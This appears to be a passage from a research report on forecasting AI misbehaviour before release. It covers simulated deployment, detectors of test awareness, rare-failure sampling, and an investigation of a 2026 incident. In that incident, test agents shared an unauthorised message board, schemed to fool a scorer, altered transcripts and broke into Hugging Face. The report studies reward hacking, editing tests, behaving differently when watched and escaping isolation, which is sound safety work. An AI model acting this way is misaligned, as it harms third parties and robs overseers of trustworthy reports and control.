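| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across 60 forecasts for the three releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But assuming unchanged rates would probably also produce a high correlation, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others.

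OpenAI registered its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 before releasing the model. The team revised them after release, but before anyone on it had seen the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, the team corrected two mistakes. One was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 instead of 267.7, which made the simulation look better than it was. The researchers therefore don't treat their final comparison with the hard prompts as confirmatory.

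### The miss on calculator hacking

Calculator hacking is when a model uses the web browser tool as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. GPT-5.4 did this 21 times as often as the simulation had predicted, and the prediction was also wrong about the direction of change.

To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. The model and the conversations were then the same as in real use, so any large difference in the rates had to come from the simulation's conditions. These accounted for most of the error in the worst forecasts, including this one. If the conditions had matched real use perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem was that they generated the replies with different software from the live product's, which they say they have since fixed. The next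 few releases will be better evidence of whether the fix worked than this explanation is.

Calculator hacking is also the only evidence that the audit in step 3 can find new problems. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that an audit of simulated conversations would have revealed it before release. But they ran the audit in retrospect, and the behaviour was common. A rarer or subtler problem would be harder to find.

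### The traffic that the simulation leaves out

The conversations came only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers also excluded Temporary Chats, employees' conversations, ChatGPT Enterprise, and any conversation with an attached file. They left out traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and from the API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own products. The forecasts are therefore weak evidence of how often a model would misread an uploaded contract or misbehave inside another company's customer service system.

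Checking the forecasts after release can't reveal errors from these omissions, because the check uses the same slice of traffic. The check also uses the same graders, so a grader that missed half of all failures would halve both the forecast and the measured rate, and the forecast would still look accurate. A company can estimate how many failures a grader misses by having people check a random sample of the replies it passed.

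The simulation also covers only one reply at a time. In preliminary tests, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. But a problem that develops over a long conversation, such as a user's growing dependence on the model, may not be visible in any single reply.

Coding agents are harder to simulate because each step depends on files, networks and earlier actions. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the damage that the simulation is meant to predict. In a separate experiment, Williams and colleagues replayed about 120,000 Codex runs by OpenAI employees, with another AI model simulating the tools. They gave this model the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

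An AI judge was then shown pairs of runs, one real and one simulated, and asked to pick the real one. It picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% with them, close to the 50% expected by chance. This is good evidence that the simulated runs were realistic, as far as that judge could tell. The evidence doesn't extend to customers' agents, because all the runs came from employees, and only runs for which OpenAI had the full state of the code were included.

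### What outside assessors can do with WildChat

Only OpenAI can replay its private conversations. To see how well outsiders could do, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, instead replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of volunteered chats from 2023 and 2024, and compared the resulting rates with those in OpenAI's real traffic.

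Williams and colleagues report that forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. If an outsider used WildChat to estimate 20 failures per 100,000 replies, the true rate could easily be about 8 or 49, and some errors would be larger. Forecasts from WildChat were right 64% of the time about which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, compared with 50% for guessing.

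It did much worse in the six categories most closely related to using tools and carrying out tasks, including calculator hacking and false claims to have finished the work. Sheahan and Carroll found that errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations had no more than two user messages, so they contain few situations where an agent could go wrong halfway through a long job.

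A model's private reasoning helps a grader tell a lie from a mistake, but outsiders usually can't read that either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error in the misalignment categories grew only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. (These figures cover more models than the 2.44 does.) But the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, as one would expect, since a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

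The researchers then used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four developers, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes scenarios, and the two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs of models. This could mean that a model's behaviour in ordinary conversations helps predict its behaviour when the stakes are high, or that Petri's overall scores mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as poor judgement about when to refuse. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. They also warn that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Using a different judge hardly changed the order, but that judge was also from OpenAI.

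Outside assessors can therefore use WildChat to roughly compare models on common failures in ordinary chat. The size of the error is known only because OpenAI compared the estimates with its private traffic. The error could be larger for another developer's models, because WildChat's users were talking to ChatGPT. Other developers could help by publishing the same comparison, without releasing any conversations.

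### When a system can recognise a test

Replaying real conversations also reduces a form of observation bias. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, test results will make it look safer than it is in use.

Williams and colleagues gave complete transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from real use or a test. This detector labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the runs in each group of traditional tests as tests. It gave the same label to 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Judging by its reasoning, it appears to have relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations that it mislabelled seem to have involved schoolwork or people trying out the model.

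Suppose a model cheats in 8% of the cases it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it told them apart as well as the detector did, it would cheat in less than 0.1% of traditional test runs, but in about 7.6% of both real and simulated conversations.

The detector's success shows that the transcripts contain enough information to recognise a test, but not that the model recognises one while working, which nobody had asked it to do, or that doing so changes its behaviour. The detector labelled every run on SWE-bench, a set of programming problems, as a test, yet a monitor that read the model's reasoning found no statement in those runs that someone was testing its alignment. Such statements appeared in 27% of runs in tests designed to elicit scheming, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

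A second monitor checked for any reasoning about oversight, such as what a grader might want. It flagged 62% of the scheming tests and 76% of the tests for reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task properly), but only 0.12% of real conversations. It also rated how much such reasoning influenced the model's decisions, from 0 to 100. The ratings averaged about 50 in the scheming tests, about 73 in the reward-hacking tests, and below 0.1 in real conversations.

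This is some evidence that awareness of tests affects behaviour, but it comes from one AI model's reading of another's stated reasoning. The test tasks differed from those in real use, and many were designed to tempt the model, so the tasks themselves could also explain a difference in behaviour. A more direct experiment would take 2,000 real tasks and add exam-like wording to a random half. If the model cheated in 80 of the unchanged tasks and 20 of the altered ones, the wording must have caused most of the difference.

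The similar rates for real and simulated conversations are reassuring about GPT-5.2. But a more capable model might notice subtler signs, such as a simulated tool that responds too quickly, so developers would need to repeat the comparison for each new model.

### Looking for rare failures

Simple random sampling works badly for very rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a random sample of 1 million has less than a 10% chance of containing even one. A 95% chance would require a sample of about 30 million. Yet a product that handles a billion conversations a month would produce about 100 such failures each month. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its experiments could not be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

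Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling: dividing the conversations into groups, sampling the riskier groups more heavily, and then correcting for the uneven sampling. In a hypothetical example, a company's assistant handles 100 million conversations, of which 1 million are requests to tidy up files. It destroys something important in one in 10,000 of these requests and in one in 10 million of its other conversations. That makes about 110 failures in total, or 1.1 per million conversations. A random sample of 100,000 would probably contain none, so the company takes 90% of its sample from the tidying requests.

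| Kind of conversation | Total | Sampled | Weight | Failures found | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying requests | 1,000,000 | 90,000 | 11.1 | 9 | 100 |
| Everything else | 99,000,000 | 10,000 | 9,900 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted estimate is 100 failures in 100 million conversations, or 1.0 per million, which is close to the truth.

As in the audit that concentrated on suspicious runs, the weak point is the group that the company sampled lightly. Finding no failures in 10,000 conversations from that group is compatible with a failure rate of up to 3 in 10,000, and at that rate the company would have missed almost 30,000 failures. A single failure found there would count as 9,900 and make the estimate about 100 times as high. Replaying old conversations also won't reveal a failure that depends on an ability no earlier model had, such as sending payments.

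Researchers can apply a similar method to the replies instead of the conversations. A model's replies vary, so it may answer the same dangerous request safely thousands of times before it gives a harmful answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, choosing the most likely word at every step, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

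To avoid generating so many answers, the researchers used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often, then gave each answer the weight

weight = probability of the answer under the original model / probability under the altered model

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the altered model once in five. If every harmful answer has become 2,000 times as likely, each one gets a weight of 1/2,000. In 500 answers from the altered model, about 100 are harmful. Their weights add up to about 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct rate of one in 10,000. The original model would probably have given no harmful answers in 500 attempts.

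In the researchers' tests, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling to produce similar estimates. It requires access to the model's internal activity, which outside assessors seldom have for commercial models. The altered model must also be able to give every harmful answer that the original could, or the estimate will be too low. Each estimate applies to only one request. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking changes in wording could shift the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so a developer still needs a representative sample of requests to estimate the rate of harm in use.

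*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often models produce extremely long or repetitive replies, using a method that needs only the replies themselves. The method generates random prompts, keeps those that produce the most extreme replies, and looks for more prompts like them, in several rounds. If each round keeps the top 10%, and 20% of the prompts left after three rounds produce replies that exceed the chosen limit, the estimated probability of exceeding that limit is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.0002. The method sometimes needed as few as 200 attempts.

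That probability is for prompts built from random combinations of word fragments, unlike what users type. Eshra and colleagues point out that it provides a common standard for comparing models but does not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

### Situations in which goals predict different outcomes

Even an accurate failure rate may be consistent with several goals the AI system could have. To tell these goals apart, an experimenter can look for situations in which they lead to different actions.

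*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) uses a maze to show how changing an agent's environment can reveal what it finds rewarding. The agent always takes the shortest route to a square, x. It would do this if only x were rewarding, but also if another square, y, gave a smaller reward and happened to lie on the way. The experimenter can move the walls to find out which is true. If the agent then settles at y when y is 4 steps away and x is 11, y must be rewarding too.

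The distances also indicate how rewarding y is. If, for example, the agent values a reward 20% less for each step of delay, y must be worth at least 0.8^7, or about 21%, as much as x.

With complete control over the environment, an experimenter could recover the agent's whole reward function. The experimenter first pairs up the outcomes and lets the agent choose between staying with one and switching to the other. Each round halves the number of candidates for the best outcome, and a similar process finds the worst. The experimenter then offers the agent a choice between each remaining outcome for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst. If the agent is indifferent between an outcome and a gamble with a 30% chance of the best and a 70% chance of the worst, that outcome is worth 0.3 on a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best.

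The experimenter can test all the outcomes at once, so the number of experiments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of outcomes and ε is the permitted error. For 16 outcomes and an error of at most 0.01, finding the best outcome takes four rounds, finding the worst takes four and placing the rest takes seven, or 15 in all.

This result is much stronger than anything possible from observing one environment, but it also requires much stronger assumptions. The agent must always act optimally, keep the same reward function in every environment, and understand each new environment perfectly. The experimenter must be able to make any action lead to any outcome, and must see what the agent would do in every situation. Even then, no experiment can rule out the possibility that the agent values everything equally. Experiments also can't determine the units of the reward, though these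 don't affect behaviour.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* considers these assumptions unlikely to hold for agents based on language models. Its own experiments with keys make a less ambitious comparison. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always picked up the key, but so would an agent whose only goal was to reach the goal square. The informative grids had a useless key, which the model sometimes collected anyway. It collected the useless key much more often when the key lay on one of two equally short routes. A weak attraction to keys would produce this pattern, because it would seldom outweigh the task but could decide between equal routes.

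The researchers also checked whether the model's mistakes came from an inaccurate internal map of the grid. They trained a classifier to reconstruct that map from the model's internal activity. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid would have been correct in the reconstructed one. This suggests that the model was often heading for the goal square but had an inaccurate map of the grid.

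Some of these matches must be coincidences, since two of the four possible moves often shorten the route on an open grid. The model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better overall than the reconstructed one, perhaps because the reconstructions were blurred. Still, the analysis shows why an experimenter who counts every wrong turn as evidence of a different goal is likely to draw the wrong conclusion.

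A company could compare the goals of its coding agent in the same way. The first situation in this constructed list is useless for that purpose, and the others are informative:

| Situation | An agent that wants working code | An agent that wants a pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| The task is solvable and the tests are sound | Solves it | Solves it |
| The task is impossible and the agent can edit the tests | Reports failure | Often edits the tests |
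| The task is impossible and the tests are locked | Reports failure | Looks for another way to pass, such as hard-coding the answers |
| The tests require a wrong answer | Reports the faulty tests | Writes code that gives the wrong answer |

The third situation also helps distinguish a goal from a habit, because an agent that had only learned to edit tests would have no reason to start hard-coding answers when it could no longer edit them.

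Impossible tasks are much more informative than ordinary ones. In the earlier comparison, an agent that wants to do the task (goal A) cheats on 0.5% of impossible tasks, while one that wants a pass mark (goal B) cheats on half of them. If the agent has goal B, an ordinary task provides an average of 0.39 nats of evidence for B, and an impossible one provides 1.96. Over ten impossible tasks, an agent with goal B has a 0.1% chance of never cheating, while one with goal A has a 95% chance.

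These tasks also largely remove the confusion between goals and skill, because skill doesn't help with an impossible task. The more skilled version of goal A would still cheat on only 0.9% of them. But the company can't use the 50% as the agent's overall cheating rate, because only a fifth of the real tasks are too hard for the agent.

Impossible tasks can look like tests. The reward-hacking tests that Williams and colleagues used included impossible coding problems, and the detector identified every run of these tests as a test. An agent trying to pass without being caught cheating might report failure honestly in such a test but cheat in deployment.

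The company could instead draw a random sample of real tasks, find those that turned out to be impossible, and replay them with simulated tools. It should record every attempt to cheat before any monitor can delete it. In a random half of the replays, it could also tell the agent that a person will review its work. If the agent almost never edits the tests when told this, but edits them in half of the other replays, neither goal in the table predicts the difference, and the company should add avoiding detection to its list of candidate goals.

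## Inferring agents' motives in the 2026 Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Outside investigators then tried to infer the agents' motives from a partial record that OpenAI had selected. The agents were not part of a public product and, according to OpenAI's technical report, ran without the safeguards that its products have. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how those products behave, but the investigators faced the same difficulties as anyone who infers a goal from deployment records.

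The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent is given a known software flaw and must use it to retrieve a secret string, or "flag". OpenAI began the runs on 7 July and meant to keep the agents apart, but the next day some of them found a way to leave each other messages. About 1,200 agents used the resulting message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, many about how to cheat on the test. Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face and gained access to private data and code. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and disclosed the incident two days later.

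METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

### How OpenAI selected the transcripts

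Each transcript contains one agent's actions and written reasoning. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts, and OpenAI soon added about 200 more. OpenAI had found these roughly 285 transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face or of the flaws that the agents exploited. On the investigators' third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts that matched a search for the message board's location. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 distinct transcripts.

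The second search was much better suited to studying motives, because an agent could match it without attacking anyone. From the first set alone, a reader would probably have concluded that nearly every agent on the board joined the attack, when about 58% did. The first set was also likely to miss agents that refused, since they would have left fewer signs of intrusion. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that stayed out because it judged the activity malicious, but one case is weak evidence of how common refusals were.

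### Tracing 100 messages

The investigators checked the transcripts against a copy of the message board. They drew 100 messages at random from those sent between 7 and 13 July, excluding fragments of files, and had an AI model search the transcripts for the action that created each one. The model found the action for 93 messages. For another six, it found the probable sender but not the action, mostly because the agent's transcript stopped early or was missing a stretch of activity. It could not trace the last message to any agent.

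From this, Wijk and colleagues estimate that the agents in their transcripts produced well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts capture a bit over 90% of it. The sample alone is slightly less conclusive, since the 95% interval for 99 messages in 100 starts just below 95%, and the interval for 93 in 100 runs from 86% to 97%. A separate estimate that resets of the agents' workspaces erased about 3% to 4% of their activity supports the higher figures.

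An earlier version of the same check had shown that the first set of 285 transcripts was missing much of the attack activity. In a random sample of 100 messages, 15 concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the investigators could trace three of them to the transcripts. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then took a larger sample containing about 300 messages clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them. Allowing for matches it had missed, it estimated the true share at roughly 30%, which means the first set lacked about 70% of the attack activity.

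Tracing messages reveals less about agents that posted few of them. If 100 agents had each posted one of the board's roughly 63,000 messages, a sample of 100 messages would have an 85% chance of including none of theirs. The search for the board's location should have found those agents, but the tracing could not confirm that it did. Agents also communicated through other channels, although the investigators believe these carried only a small share of the relevant messages.

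### What changed between drafts

At the start of August, the investigators wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions. They did not know how complete their data were and had received the full copy of the board late on their last day. Their second draft described how agents reasoned about ethics and how the board had developed, but they were still very unsure how sophisticated the coordination was and warned that they might be missing important events.

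With the larger set, the researchers could match messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and reconstruct projects that had occupied hundreds of agents before the attack. A term they had taken for a phase of one project turned out to be the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. They also learned that agents had altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. An earlier scan for deception had missed these alterations. Every alteration the researchers found was an obvious test, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

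Some findings still rest on the original, smaller set of 285 transcripts. The investigators scanned between 10 and 30 of these to see whether agents understood that the attack was outside their task. They found strong evidence that agents often did, but the scan cannot show how often this was true across the whole board.

### The scorer or the answers

Early accounts described the attack as a search for answers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test.

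The best evidence against that account is that the agents already had a way to get the answers. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and inferred that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained without using the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so they could have passed by submitting the flags.

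If the agents had wanted only the answers, they would have had little reason to continue. If they wanted a pass and believed that the scorer would check their method, they would probably look for ways to fool it. Most of the board's activity from the evening of 9 July until the attack began consisted of projects to do this. Many agents were also confident that their tasks were impossible, so they had little reason to think there was a legitimate solution to steal.

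The agents' stated reasons distinguish the two motives less clearly. Wijk and colleagues had AI models read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new participants, and label every reason each agent gave.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other runs | 89 |
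| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both of the first two labels, so these counts hardly distinguish the motives. The conclusion depends more on a further classification of each agent's main motive. This was the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or records of other runs for about 30%. An agent might want records of other runs to copy a solution or to see how the scorer had judged those runs. Wijk and colleagues say the two motives were often ambiguous and they had no time to inspect the labels carefully.

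The 100 agents were not a random sample of the 700 attackers. Without any assumptions about the other 600, the share of attackers whose main motive was the scorer could be anywhere from 9% to 94%. The true share is unlikely to be near either limit, but agents that started the effort may have had different reasons from those that joined once it was succeeding. The search for Hugging Face credentials apparently began with an agent that wanted a restricted dataset of another model's runs on a similar test.

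The message board may also have created some of the agents' interest in the scorer. All 100 agents had been in contact with the board, where others were discussing how to fool the scorer. Their reasoning shows what agents thought after reading those discussions, which may differ from what the same model would think when working alone.

### Agents that helped each other

Some agents took risks that made no sense if each was only trying to get a passing score for itself. They volunteered for experiments that could end their runs, so that other agents could learn how the scorer worked. In their written reasoning, they often described this as helping their peers or the collective. One agent agreed to end its run early even though it had a very large budget left.

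Many of the agents that volunteered for these experiments had little to lose. One believed that seeing the flag had already spoiled its chance of passing, which it reasoned might be close to zero. Another agent had proposed one of the experiments but dropped its own attempt shortly before submitting its answer, because it judged the risk of failing too high. An agent that cared mainly about passing itself, and about others passing once its own chance seemed lost, could have acted in either way.

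Obedience is another possible explanation. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had in some cases included collaboration with other agents, so they may have treated requests on the board as instructions. A quarter of the 100 agents gave an assignment or a division of labour as a reason for joining the attack. How much this training contributed was outside the investigation's scope.

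Many agents had no clear plan for how the attack would help them. They hoped to find something interesting and share it with the board. Wanting to understand the scorer therefore describes the wider project better than it describes every agent's reason for joining the attack.

The agents' final submissions would have been useful evidence, but a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at about 01:30 on 12 July, for reasons the investigators do not know. Many of them probably never got to use what they had learned.

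### Why the transcripts give no rate of misconduct

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 used the board. That would be 6% of 20,000 agents or 2% of 60,000. Neither figure would be the rate of cheating, because agents that never found the board may have cheated alone, reported failure or solved their tasks honestly. The search for the board's location could not return transcripts from those agents, so weighting the transcripts it did return cannot correct for their absence.

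Impossible tasks make the rate harder to interpret. ExploitGym's developers had not planned to include such tasks, but they estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat through the shared system usually had impossible tasks.

In a hypothetical example, a company launches 40,000 agents and gives 14,000 of them impossible tasks. If 1,200 agents use the board, 1,000 with impossible tasks and 200 without, then about 7% of the first group used it, compared with 0.8% of the second. Transcripts from the board could supply the 1,000 and the 200, but not the group totals of 14,000 and 26,000. Without those totals, nobody can tell how much the impossible tasks contributed to use of the board, or predict what would happen in a product whose tasks are mostly solvable.

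The investigators give one rate with a clear denominator. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined the attack. But these agents had already spent hours on an unauthorised board and were reading the same messages, so their decisions were not 533 independent pieces of evidence about the model. A selection-adjusted comparison of goals would have to account for the influence of those shared messages and for how each goal affected an agent's chance of reaching the board.

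### Limits on the investigation

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. This excluded earlier incidents during training and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The agreed questions covered what the agents did and how they reasoned, but not whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, how it arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

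OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. The company limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30 snippets, while the private version had more than 100. Readers have to rely on paraphrases of the remaining passages, some of which the investigators mark as uncertain.

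The volume of text was also a problem. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read them. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent missed a large amount of data when making a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

Most of the analysis used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators found that it often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reading about. In one summary, it failed to make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. They noticed no deliberate lies but were not confident that they would have detected them. This matters most for findings that a behavior was rare or absent, such as the finding that agents rarely reasoned about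 hiding from people. If the model read the transcripts too charitably, it could have missed cases that contradict that finding. A useful test would be to have a different developer's model read a random sample of the transcripts and have people check where the two models disagree.

### The dispute over access

Critics objected that OpenAI had too much control over the investigation for it to count as independent. The company chose the dates and questions, could redact the report, and would decide whether to invite the same investigators back. Some argued that the investigators should have refused to take part, or protested publicly, when they could not examine the earlier activity in which agents had first learned to coordinate.

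One of the investigators replied that root causes had been outside the agreed scope. According to the report, METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 at normal prices. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions and point out that OpenAI answered their questions and supplied more data when they asked.

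The history of the drafts partly supports the investigators, since OpenAI provided the larger set after they had shown that the first was incomplete. But they had less access than METR wanted for a full investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had called for outsiders to be able to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour and search the training data. The investigators could do none of this with the research model responsible for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and restricted researchers' access.

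### OpenAI's own account

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI released a 37-page report on the same day as the investigators' 91-page one. OpenAI drew partly on the investigators' work, but the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims.

OpenAI describes the attack as a by-product of the models' attempts to solve the evaluations. It says the agents inferred that Hugging Face might host models, datasets and solutions relevant to their tasks. OpenAI gives more weight to the search for solutions than Wijk and colleagues do. Both accounts are consistent with agents trying to pass the evaluations, since an agent with that aim might look for either a solution or a way to fool the scorer.

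OpenAI's report also covers earlier events that the investigators could not examine. On 12 May, an agent in training left a note asking other agents for a file it could not reach. The next day, another agent that needed the same file reasoned that the exercise might have come from Hugging Face, and searched the site using a credential that someone had exposed online. In June, OpenAI's staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym evaluation, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

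The May episodes suggest that the July agents may have looked beyond the test out of habit, and that their inference about the scorer determined what they looked for. The July transcripts cannot rule this out. In OpenAI's account, the May agents were looking for a missing file, not for information about a scorer. Agents based on the research model had also trained while an unintended message board and internet access were available, so they may have learned to look for other agents and outside resources whenever a task stalled.

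An experiment could help separate these explanations. OpenAI could give agents impossible tasks in a simulated network, provide the correct flag, and tell a random half that the scorer will accept it however they obtained it. If a wish to pass best explains their behaviour, those agents should submit the flag and stop. If they keep searching for credentials and other agents, a learned habit or a broader interest in gaining access would explain it better. OpenAI could run this on GPT-5.6 Sol, but that model made up only about 5% of the agents in the attack, and the research model may have behaved differently.
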